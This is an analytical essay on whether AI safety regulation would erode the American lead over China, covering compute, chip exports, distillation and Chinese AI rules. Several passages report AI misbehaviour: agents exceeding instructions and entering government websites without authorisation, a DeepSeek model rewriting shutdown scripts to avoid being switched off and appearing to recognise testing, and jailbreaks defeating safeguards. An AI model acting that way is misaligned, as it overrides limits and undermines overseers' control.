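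Alexander's American example is Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination. As passed, it required organisations that use AI for important decisions to assess every year whether the system discriminates, notify the people affected and let them appeal. Alexander considers SB 53's burden trivial but thinks Colorado's law could do real damage, because schools, hospitals and small businesses would have to comply and some might give up on AI. Someone who thinks the race depends on how widely a country uses AI should worry much more about Colorado's law than about SB 53.

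Official estimates show that rules on businesses that use AI can cost far more than rules on frontier developers. Rinehart reports that economists working for California put the first-year cost of the state's privacy rules on automated decisions at $835 million, spread over tens of thousands of businesses. At the study's wage of about $91 an hour, that is roughly nine million hours of work, compared with the 5,000 hours that the federal reporting rule for frontier developers would have taken. Rinehart puts the cost of the California rules over ten years at $18 billion to $28 billion, but this looks too high, since the official annual figures he quotes add up to about $3 billion at most. Even at the lower total, critics who say that AI regulation costs billions have a point about rules on users, but it is a mistake to use the same figure against a law that covers eight developers.

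### Pacing slows development on purpose

Supporters of pacing can't defend it with Alexander's 1% figure, because pacing rules are meant to slow developers down. Altman grants that such measures have "significant costs", and ABC News reports that the measures he named were safety cases and monitoring. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to build or use.

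If progress were proportional to the compute spent on improving capabilities, the cut from 66% to 20% in Dean and Larsen's example would slow a company to less than a third of its earlier pace. The actual slowdown would probably be smaller, because researchers would drop their least promising experiments first, but it would still be far greater than any that SB 53 could cause.

The premise that the rule would slow American developers is therefore true of pacing, which is designed to slow them. Its supporters have to argue that the United States can tolerate the delay, that China would slow down too, or that coming second would be better than the dangers of going faster. Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that people might one day propose safety rules strong enough to slow American AI substantially, and that the threat from China could then be a relevant reply. It is a mistake to cite the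 delay from pacing as an argument against SB 53, or the small delay from SB 53 as an argument for pacing.

### Delays that no law required

Developers sometimes slow down voluntarily, but estimates of how much a rule would delay them usually assume that they would otherwise run at full speed. In August 2026, OpenAI paused parts of its work on a model called Astra, although no law required it to. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this was the first public example of a leading laboratory slowing a model specifically because of cybersecurity concerns. OpenAI had also stopped its largest reinforcement learning run and had not said when it would resume, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*.

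In September OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models, just after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by getting into government websites without authorisation (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). A week later it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had become more persistent in completing tasks but "didn't quite meet the bar" because of the risk of unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI had planned to release it in October (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026).

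Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra delayed a release, but the pauses in training set OpenAI back more because they delayed development itself, which SB 53 never requires. OpenAI chose to stop, and a less cautious rival would have carried on. But a developer can't count on having the choice. In June, for example, the administration's ban kept two Anthropic models off the market for a couple of weeks because of doubts about their safeguards.

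These events are good evidence that unsafe models cause delays, but SB 53 was in force the whole time, so they are not evidence that safety laws prevent such delays. Whether a rule saves time overall depends on how much it reduces the chance of a serious accident. Suppose an accident would stop American development for six months. A rule that delays developers by three days a year would save as much time as it loses if it cut the yearly chance of such an accident by just under two percentage points. A rule that delays them by a month a year would have to cut it by about 17 points, which is possible only if the chance without the rule is at least that high.

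## How large the American lead is and what would shrink it

Whether a delay of a week or a month could erase the American lead depends on how long the lead is. In June 2026 David Sacks estimated it at six to nine months and warned that the United States could lose it through overregulation (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). Most measurements from the second half of 2026 are lower, at three to seven months.

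### Measuring the lead in months

The usual way to measure the lead is to find when an American model first matched the best Chinese model's score on a set of tests. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) does this with a combined score from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best publicly available model by then, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

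The size of the lead depends on when it is measured. When Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, the lag was only 64 days. It then grew by a day every day, because nobody released a better open-weight model. Epoch AI, a research group, averages out these changes, and on its own index the best open-weight models have been four months behind since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates the lag at 4.4 months, using METR's data on how long a task a model can complete. On that estimate, the best closed models can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as those the best open ones can.

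The lead seems to be longer in cybersecurity. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch AI on 16 October 2026, Barry found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute had tested two slightly older Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts them four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

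People in the industry revised their guesses about the American lead during the year. In May Dario Amodei said China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber abilities. Moonshot released Kimi K3 ten weeks later, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, judged that Kimi K3 had cut the overall gap to perhaps three to five months, from a much-debated six to nine.

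The American government has run its own tests, but the results are harder to convert into a lead in months. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, reported that the best American model it tested solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. Its most quoted finding, which Anthropic cites, is that one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. That is a good reason to worry about Chinese models, but it doesn't measure how far behind they are.

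### What the measurements miss

Most of these figures compare open-weight models with closed ones. That roughly measures the American lead over China, because the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind on Raschka's measure, three months further back than Kimi. But Anthropic observed in May that Chinese laboratories seemed to be keeping their best models to themselves. If one of them has a closed model that beats Kimi, the American lead is shorter than Raschka's figure.

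American companies also have models that the public can't use. For example, Anthropic gave selected partners Claude Mythos Preview two months before it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Raschka warns that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models. Private models are the relevant ones for questions such as which side could first break into the other's power grid, but outsiders can't compare them.

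This also makes the measurements a poor guide to how a safety rule affects the lead. A rule that made American companies wait a month before each release would shorten the measured lead by a month, even if their laboratories stayed just as far ahead.

Training aimed at tests, by contrast, probably makes Chinese models look closer to American ones than they are. Developers can train a model on problems like those in a well-known public test, which raises its score more than its ability. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared results on nine public tests and eight whose questions are secret. Open models were four to six months behind on the public tests and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. Training for the public tests may explain the difference, but the private tests may also measure different skills.

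Old tests are a further problem because they can't separate good models once all of them get nearly full marks. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, therefore divides the history of open models into eras and judges each by the tests that mattered at the time. The lead is roughly three to seven months in the published measurements for 2026, but the true figure could easily be outside that range.

### The gap in computing power

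The United States is much further ahead in compute than in models. CSIS, a Washington think tank, estimated in *Securing the AGI Laurel* that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million. The American lead in computing power is larger than this threefold lead in chips, because the American chips are better. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that wants tight export controls, put the American lead in AI supercomputers at about fivefold in *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (October 2025).

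Those figures cover the compute each country already had. IFP's best-known numbers are projections of the new compute each would add in 2026, measured in units of Nvidia's flagship B300 chip. IFP expected American companies to produce 6.89 million units and Chinese companies to produce 167,000. If China got none of the American chips, American buyers would get three-quarters of them, or 5.17 million units, which is 31 times what China would add. If China smuggled in 4% of American production, it would have another 276,000 units, and the American advantage would fall to between 11 and 12 times. IFP then worked out what would happen if Trump let Nvidia sell China the B30A, a chip with half the power of a B300 at about half the price.

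| American chips that China obtains in 2026 | New American compute as a multiple of China's |
|---|---|
| None | 31 |
| Smuggled chips only | 11.2 to 11.7 |
| B30As, at China's share of Nvidia's revenue before the 2022 controls | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| B30As, with Chinese companies stockpiling them | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Large sales by all American chip companies | From 1.6 to a Chinese advantage of 1.1 |

The lower figure in each range assumes that factories can't make extra chips, so every chip that goes to China is one that American or allied buyers lose.

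Trump did not allow the B30A, but in December 2025 he allowed the H200, an older and weaker chip. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) estimated that with no exports or smuggling, the American advantage would be 21-fold to 49-fold, depending on how much developers use faster, less precise arithmetic that only the newer chips support. Unrestricted H200 sales would reduce the advantage to between 1.2-fold and 6.7-fold.

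### What China has received

Chip sales to China are still far from unrestricted. In January 2026 the administration began reviewing applications to export Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, pressed his staff to approve them faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. But in July he told a House committee that the quantity shipped was "trivial" (ChinaTechNews' *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026)).

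According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), the committee released records in November that list licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, all marked "Approved, not shipped".

This was partly because Beijing also controlled imports of the chips. In August it let in the first H200s, for ByteDance and Tencent, under case-by-case licences. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company had to keep most of its American allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, outside mainland China.

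Sales then picked up and stopped again. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed products from the H200's generation to China in the quarter to 25 October. On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping them. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent (Reuters, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). Nvidia also left such sales out of its next forecast (Betz, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, 2026).

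IFP quotes prices of $40,000 to $55,000 for an H200, so $2.4 billion would buy about 44,000 to 60,000 of them. As a rough estimate, adding those to China's supply in the smuggling case lowers the American advantage from 11.7 to about 11.3. If all 879,000 licensed chips had arrived and each had been as powerful as an H200, the advantage would have been about 7.7.

Smuggling has contributed far more. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought China the equivalent of 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2025, about a third of all its compute. An H200 has about the same processing power as an H100, so the smuggled total is more than ten times what Nvidia sold legally in the autumn quarter. The uncertainty range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, but court cases and press investigations alone account for nearly 300,000. Anyone who wants to protect the lead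 should therefore care a great deal about enforcing the existing chip rules. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander complains that the bureau responsible has only about $50 million a year for its work on chips.

### Why ten times the compute gives a lead of only a few months

Alexander estimated that safety rules might reduce a tenfold American compute advantage to 9.8-fold, and equates a tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years. But Chinese models are closer behind than that, so something must be offsetting much of the advantage.

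One possible reason is that several American companies split their country's compute and use much of it to serve customers. To keep up, China needs only one developer with enough chips. CSIS therefore argues that total compute matters less than whether China can concentrate its compute in one developer.

Better algorithms may also matter more than Alexander assumed. In May Anthropic wrote that most gains in AI had historically come from using more compute. In December its chief science officer, Kaplan, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. The two statements cover different periods, so both could be true. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and the May paper gives a reason: finding better algorithms takes many experiments. But once someone has found a better algorithm, rivals can copy it without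 buying more chips.

Alexander's conclusion about mild rules still holds after this correction. Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability sixfold each year. At that rate, researchers make up for a 2% loss of compute in about four days. At the older estimate of threefold a year, they take about a week, which would still leave most of a three-month lead.

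Kaplan's claim gives opponents more reason to worry about rules that take researchers' time or stop their experiments, since that work has produced most of the recent progress. The chip advantage also gives the United States less room for a long delay than Alexander's one to two years suggests.

### When a delay in America also delays China

A slowdown in the United States would also slow China if Chinese developers depend on American models. Let L be the lead before the rule, d the delay the rule causes in the United States, and s the share of that delay that passes on to China. Then:

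new lead = L − d(1 − s)

If s is 0, China carries on at full speed. If s is 1, both countries slow down equally and the lead stays the same. The table is illustrative and assumes a lead of three months.

| Delay in the United States | Lead if s = 0 | Lead if s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2 months | 2.5 months |
| 6 months | 3 months behind | Level |

The United States loses its lead when the delay d is greater than L/(1 − s). If the lead L is three months, the delay must exceed three months when s is 0, and six months when s is 0.5. A week's delay, roughly equivalent to Alexander's 2%, would leave a lead of about two and three-quarter months even if none of the delay passed on to China. Contrary to the objection, the lead is therefore large enough to survive disclosure rules, though it may well be too small to survive a one-sided American pause of six months or a year.

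The formula treats s as fixed, which makes long delays look better than they should. As Chinese developers catch up, they have less to learn from American models, so s should fall towards zero as the lead disappears.

The effect on the lead also depends on what a rule delays. If it postpones public releases while American laboratories keep working, the laboratories lose little time and Chinese developers wait longer for new models to copy, so the real lead could grow. If it slows the laboratories but leaves their existing models on sale, Chinese developers can keep learning from those models while they catch up.

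### How much Chinese developers learn from American models

A September 2026 analysis, summarised in ChinaTechNews' *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (2026), makes the strongest claim for a high s. It compares the United States to a speedboat and China to the water skier behind it. If the boat slows down, so does the skier. Its evidence is distillation, which Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment says Chinese developers rely on because they have only about a tenth of America's compute.

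The comparison assumes that s is 1, which is very unlikely. Unlike a water skier, who has no engine, Chinese developers have their own chips, researchers and ideas. They would still make progress without American models to learn from, though more slowly.

There is good evidence that distillation happens on a large scale. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic said that when it released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. This would be expected if Chinese progress depended partly on American releases. But Anthropic competes with these companies and wants the government to act against them, and the number of exchanges doesn't measure how much they improved the Chinese models.

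Chinese developers can also learn from theft and published research. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing documents about the company's AI supercomputers to benefit Chinese firms. Helen Toner, an expert on China and AI, argued in Foreign Affairs in 2023 that Chinese language models relied heavily on American research and technology, according to a summary by CSET, her research centre at Georgetown University. That was fair in 2023, but Chinese laboratories have since published important methods of their own.

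A rival can sometimes catch up just by seeing that a method works. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and kept its raw reasoning hidden. DeepSeek matched it 130 days later, by Raschka's count. Interconnects's accounts of two Chinese laboratories suggest that they do more than copy. It says DeepSeek changed direction quickly and released a reasoning model before many American companies did, and it describes Kimi K3 as the work of a laboratory that does well at all the known ingredients, from data to architecture.

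Nobody has measured s. It is very probably between zero and one, and the table uses 0.5 for convenience. It also varies with policy. If the United States blocked distillation and theft, its lead would probably grow, but less of any later American slowdown would pass on to China. Supporters of safety rules therefore can't count on both a large lead protected from copying and China having to slow down whenever America does.

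### Opposing safety rules while selling chips

Alexander accuses some opponents of safety rules of inconsistency, because they say the United States must not lose any of its lead yet support selling China the chips that would shrink it most. His main example is Sacks, who fought safety rules while, in Alexander's account, helping to dismantle export controls and anti-smuggling efforts. On IFP's figures, large B30A sales would have cut the American advantage in new compute from more than 11-fold to about twofold, a far bigger loss than the 2% that Alexander attributes to safety rules. The charge doesn't apply to opponents such as Vinod Khosla, who wants strong export controls as well as light regulation.

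The usual reply is that sales keep China dependent on American technology. If Chinese developers can buy Nvidia's chips, they will build their software around those chips, and Huawei will lose customers whose money and experience would help it improve. On this view, cutting off sales protects the American lead for a few years and then creates a serious competitor.

IFP responds that it expects Huawei to sell every chip it makes, whether or not Nvidia is in the market, because it can make so few. American chips would therefore add to China's supply rather than replace Chinese ones. IFP also says Beijing can create demand for Huawei by keeping foreign chips out of some uses. Anthropic makes a similar point about supply, citing an analysis that Huawei would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It adds that Beijing's main programmes to build a chip industry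 began years before the export controls.

Events in 2026 have weakened the dependence argument. Washington offered China better chips than it could make, and Beijing rationed them. James writes that Chinese chips had already cornered the home market by August. Beijing is turning down good chips to protect its own manufacturers, so it does not intend to stay dependent. IFP wrongly expected China's restrictions on Nvidia's chips to be short-lived or to become narrower, and it underestimated how long China would tolerate a shortage.

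Alexander answers two other arguments for selling chips to China. Some people say that a shortage of chips forces Chinese researchers to become more efficient, so export controls make them stronger. He replies that strict safety rules should then make American researchers stronger too, by leaving them with fewer chips, and that nobody who makes this argument accepts that conclusion. Others want to keep the American lead modest so that China doesn't panic and put everything into catching up. Alexander points out that someone who wants a modest lead can't object to a safety rule on the grounds that it might shrink the lead.

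Someone can consistently oppose safety rules and favour chip sales if they measure the race by foreign use of American technology, as Brad Smith does, because chip sales then count as a gain. But they give up the argument that America can't spare a few weeks, and have to show instead that even a disclosure law would drive away American companies' foreign customers.

AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* suggests a compromise in which American companies could sell chips as good as those China already makes in commercial quantities, and the government would limit the number sold, taking into account the overall compute advantage. Nvidia could then compete with Huawei without giving Chinese developers anything much better than they could buy at home. The H200 would probably have failed this test when Trump approved its sale to China, since IFP reports that it had about a third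 more processing power than Huawei's best chip and that Huawei did not plan to match it until late 2027.

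## Whether China regulates AI and is running the same race

The Chinese government issued its first binding rules on algorithms on the last day of 2021, and it has since regulated synthetic media, chatbots and AI companions. China is therefore no longer the unregulated rival that Eric Schmidt described earlier in 2021, when he said that "China is not busy stopping things because of regulation". But people who say that safety rules would make the US lose the race could still be right that Chinese rules do little to slow Chinese developers, and that the US and China want the same thing from AI.

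### What a Chinese company must do

*China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) traces the first rules to 2017, when the Communist Party turned against ByteDance's news apps. Algorithms chose what each user saw, and the party thought this threatened its control over public discussion. The rules told platforms to "actively transmit positive energy" and to adjust their lists of trending topics by hand. Officials also added protections that had little to do with censorship, including limits on price discrimination and safeguards for delivery workers scheduled by algorithms.

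The same rules created a registry. A company whose algorithm could sway public opinion must tell the government how it trained the algorithm and on what data, and must assess the algorithm's security. The Chinese word for security, *anquan*, also means safety, so a Chinese "AI safety" rule may be about censorship or about accidents.

Rules on "deep synthesis", or synthetic media, followed in November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They require conspicuous labels on generated content that might mislead people, and require users to register under their real names.

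ChatGPT prompted the most important rules, which took effect in August 2023 and cover generative AI services offered to the public in China. Before launching one, a company has to:

1. Screen its training data for prohibited material.
2. Ask the model thousands of questions on sensitive subjects, from "incitement to subvert state power" to age discrimination. The model must answer at least 90% of them "correctly", according to Sheehan (2026), in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China*.
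3. Show that the model doesn't refuse too readily. A 2024 technical standard lets it refuse at most 5% of a set of questions that it ought to answer.
4. Register the model with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and wait for approval.

This is close to licensing, since the company can't launch until the regulator accepts its filing. Baidu presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 but could not open it to the general public until 31 August. Approval later became more routine, and the regulator had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025. But the rules apply only to services for the Chinese public. A company can train a model, use it internally or offer it abroad without passing the test, so the rules delay releases much more than development.

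Since September 2025, China has also required AI-generated content to carry a visible label and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Mills (2026), in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*, reports that the regulator punished two ByteDance apps, Jianying and Jimeng AI, for breaking the labelling rules. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributes the tougher enforcement in 2026 to the labelling rules and to new rules for particular sectors.

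The newest rules cover AI companions, chatbots that people use for friendship or romance. Carnegie Endowment (2026) described the draft as a significant expansion from protecting censorship to addressing wider social harms. Five agencies issued the final version in April 2026, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins, and it took effect on 15 July. It bans virtual partners and relatives for minors. According to the University of Cologne, a service must remind users of the time after two hours of continuous use. It must also undergo a security assessment at launch, after major technical changes, and when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users.

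A separate measure, also from April, requires universities, institutes and companies to set up ethics committees that review AI projects before they proceed. Some high-risk projects also need a review by outside experts. How much this slows research will depend on standards that official institutes are still writing, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. China still has no general AI law. Three groups of legal scholars have drafted one, but two articles in state media in April argued that it was too early for such a law.

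### How companies bargain with regulators

Chinese companies can't easily challenge these rules in court, but they often get the rules changed before they take effect. The April 2023 draft on generative AI required training data to be true and accurate. Chinese models, like others, were trained on sources such as Reddit and Wikipedia, which contain much that China censors. *Move fast, but obey the rules*, a New York Times article in The Star, says the draft would have set companies back by months. The final rules only required developers to take effective measures to improve their data, and applied the information controls to the output of services offered to the public.

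ChinAI's *Big Tech v. the Chinese Government in New AI Companion Regs*, by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, gives other examples of Chinese tech regulation being weakened or resisted. The first version of a security standard told developers to blacklist certain data sources, but later versions dropped the blacklist. Alibaba and Tencent refused to hand over customers' loan data to a national credit-scoring scheme. The draft rules for AI companions required a person to take over the conversation if a user seemed suicidal. The final text asks for "necessary intervention measures" and a call to a guardian or emergency contact. But regulators also tightened the protections for children, so companies don't get everything they want.

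The Chinese government will slow an industry down when it is worried enough. Carmakers expected approval for some types of self-driving system in 2025 and had begun preparing to mass-produce vehicles with these systems. Officials delayed the approvals after three students died that March in a Xiaomi car using assisted driving.

Flexible enforcement also leaves companies unsure whether they comply. When Zhipu, the developer now called Z.ai, sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, it warned investors that it couldn't be certain regulators would always find it compliant. China's experience also supports the fear that AI rules lead to state control. Human Rights in China (2026) cites research showing that political requirements have increasingly entered the country's technical standards for generative AI, including those labelled as safety. The Communist Party controlled speech long before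 it regulated chatbots, so the rules did not create the censorship, but they show how a government can use the power to approve models for its own ends.

### Sheehan's argument

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed a testing order that he had earlier postponed to protect the American lead. Matt Sheehan argued the next day that China has had the world's most extensive and burdensome AI regulations for four years and largely caught up with the United States over the same period. In mid-2023, China's best models were far behind. Its new tests delayed launches for months, and some companies abandoned generative AI for industrial uses. Yet by early 2025, DeepSeek's models were good enough to alarm American investors.

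Sheehan argues that capital, research talent and computing power matter far more than policy, and he doesn't claim that regulation helped China catch up. China produces more top AI researchers than any other country, and companies such as Alibaba have the engineers to build at scale. He attributes America's recovery over the past year to its developers having much more money and compute.

He also thinks China regulated well. Officials call their approach "small, fast, flexible". They issue narrow rules one at a time and leave many details to technical standards that companies help write. In 2022 the regulators had only a crude understanding of algorithms, but they learned enough from years of meetings and test results to enforce the rules more sensibly.

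China's progress under its AI rules is good evidence against the idea that any serious regulation would cripple an AI industry. It is much weaker evidence against a delay of a few months, because nobody can observe how fast Chinese developers would have moved without the rules. In 2023 Chinese researchers estimated that their country's language models were at least two or three years behind American ones. By most measurements they are now three to seven months behind, so they have gained at least 17 months. If regulation had delayed them by six months, an outsider would have seen only a slightly slower recovery, but six months is as long as most estimates of the entire American lead. Comparisons of the leading laboratories also leave out the companies that gave up on generative AI.

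Regulation may slow a follower less than a leader, because a follower can copy. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models. Chan (2026), testifying to another House committee that April, accepted that this extraction, known as distillation, was serious but said it could not fully explain the results, because Chinese laboratories publish innovations that American researchers recognise as genuine. Jernite, Chen and colleagues go further in *China's AI Policies*, arguing that American companies' own figures show very little copying. They cite DeepSeek, which accounted for only about 150,000 of the 16 million exchanges with Claude that Anthropic complained of. This is fair for DeepSeek, but MiniMax accounted for some 13 million. American developers have no stronger foreign models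 to copy, so they might lose more ground under a rule that Chinese developers could absorb.

The comparison with China is also limited because its rules cover different risks. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told the New York Times that California makes companies plan for an AI system that escapes human control or kills many people, while China's rules focus more on information and data protection. China's rules also delay releases more than development, so its experience is almost no guide to the effects of pacing or pausing development. It is most relevant to disclosure rules and tests before release.

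Sheehan's argument also creates a problem for some supporters of safety rules. If China's regulations hardly slow its developers, they do little to offset any delay that American rules cause. Supporters therefore can't easily argue both that rules like China's barely slow development and that they hold Chinese companies back enough to protect the American lead.

### What became of the 2023 version

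"The Illusion of China's AI Prowess", which Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding published in Foreign Affairs in June 2023, also argued that the United States could regulate AI without falling behind China. But its reasons were that Chinese developers were already far behind and that strict censorship would make it hard for them to build useful chatbots. One Chinese chief executive joked to Xiao that the country's models weren't allowed to count to ten, because eight and nine recall the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989.

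| Claim in 2023 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Chinese language models are years behind, not months | Wrong now: most estimates are three to seven months |
| Chinese progress depends heavily on foreign research | Partly overtaken: distillation continues, but Chinese laboratories also publish important methods |
| Heavy-handed rules could seriously impede Chinese companies | Mostly overtaken: regulators softened the 2023 draft and the companies caught up |
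| A shortage of advanced chips holds China back | Still true, although Chinese chips had 41% of the home market in 2025, according to Chan |
| China is not about to surge ahead of the United States | Still true |

The article appeared a month before the final rules on generative AI, so its prediction about regulation was partly about a draft that never took effect. Its judgement that China wouldn't surge ahead has held up, but its main reason for reassurance has not. Three years ago a supporter of regulation could say that America had time to spare, but a supporter today has to show that there is time for each rule.

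A sceptic might also point out that the two arguments reach the same conclusion from nearly opposite facts. In 2023 China's strict rules were given as a reason to expect it to stay behind, while in 2026 Sheehan uses them as evidence that a country can regulate and catch up. His version is more persuasive because it explains something that has already happened, but the reversal is a reason not to treat China's record as proof of what American rules would do.

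### What the Chinese government wants from AI

Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, testified that Chinese policymakers want AI to be a general-purpose technology that makes the rest of the economy more productive. He said their goal is not artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual task as well as a person. He described China as running "several different AI races": to make models cheaper to run, spread their use, put AI into physical machines, and make its own chips.

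China's main national programme, AI Plus (or AI+), aims to bring AI into manufacturing, healthcare, scientific research, education and government services. Robots are a particular priority because China already has the factories and suppliers to build them. One company, Unitree, said it made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Chinese developers also give away the weights of many of their models, which has made the models popular abroad and cheap to adopt at home. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that open models speed up deployment in factories and logistics, and that this deployment produces real-world data.

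Spending fits Chan's description. Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, or roughly $18 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a total of $650 billion in 2026, an average of more than $160 billion each. If China's government were determined to reach AGI first, it would probably try harder to close that gap.

Some Chinese companies do aim to build AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that AGI was the company's goal. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI his company's primary objective in February 2025, and that September he described a path beyond it to superintelligence. Chan acknowledges these aims but thinks policymakers and the industry as a whole have other priorities.

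He also attributes those priorities partly to China's shortage of chips and capital, which makes them less reassuring. A government that can't win on computing power has good reason to compete on something else, and might change its mind if it obtained more chips. President Xi Jinping already ranks AI with the steam engine and electricity. Beijing could also use AGI without having aimed for it, because the party would have authority over DeepSeek or Alibaba if either company built it.

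The claim that both countries are running the same race is partly true. Several leading companies in each country want the most capable AI possible, but Beijing's policy puts more weight on using AI widely.

China and the United States can be military rivals in AI even if neither wants AGI. Anthropic reports that Chinese military strategists see what they call "intelligentization" as a way to catch up with and eventually surpass American forces. China's army has bought commercial AI systems, including DeepSeek models used to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. *Red Lines* (2026), an American report on Chinese AI and national security, lists at least seven Chinese developers with formidable models and describes them as a serious and growing threat. These are reasons to care about the American lead, and they count most against a long pause in training, which would eventually leave the Pentagon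 with older models.

### Safety practice in Chinese laboratories

Chinese developers publish much less about their models' dangerous abilities than China's regulations might suggest. Anthropic cites a finding that only 3 of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. None had disclosed testing whether their models could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

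SemiAnalysis more recently counted models instead of companies, reviewing 857 that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the researchers could match published safety results to 31 of the models, and only nine had results at or before launch. They found no safety disclosure for 813.

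The 3.6% figure somewhat exaggerates the problem. It includes models from years when hardly any developers published such tests, and some may have run tests without publishing them. It also comes without a comparable figure for American companies, some of which perform badly too. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades only to DeepSeek, the American company xAI and the French company Mistral. Still, nine companies together published only nine sets of results by launch day in more than five years, which is a very poor record.

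Official testing has not filled the gap. A state-backed institute found high risks in Chinese models but left most of the results anonymous, as ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* explains. Seventeen Chinese companies have made voluntary safety commitments, according to China Daily. The Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of a large AI conference in Shanghai, found that laboratories tend to treat safety as a matter of compliance, while regulators still focus on information security and content.

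In a sign of improvement, DeepSeek let outsiders publish a detailed assessment of one of its models in November 2026. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical dangers, manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek paid for the work but could not change or veto the findings. The model could help people find and exploit software flaws, though it couldn't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. Overall, its dangerous abilities were below those of the best open and closed models.

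In tests without added guardrails, the model rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of relevant cases to avoid being switched off. Guardrails cut this to 12%. Concordia AI urges caution about these figures because the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested. When attackers adapted their methods to get round the safeguards, safety scores fell by about 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails restored some of the lost points, but anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without them.

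Chinese research on frontier AI safety is growing too. Concordia AI counted 57 papers in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reports that Z.ai released its GLM-5.3 model in stages and that ByteDance has set up a new safety department.

The Chinese government now openly discusses the danger of AI escaping human control. ChinaTechNews' *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026) describes a 2024 safety framework that addressed the danger and a 2025 version that developed the idea. A third version, in September 2026, extended the guidance to AI agents and open-source models. But these frameworks are nonbinding guidance, and officials have not always treated the problem as urgent. According to AI Safety in China,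 a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control over AGI as a medium-to-low priority in late 2025 because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term.

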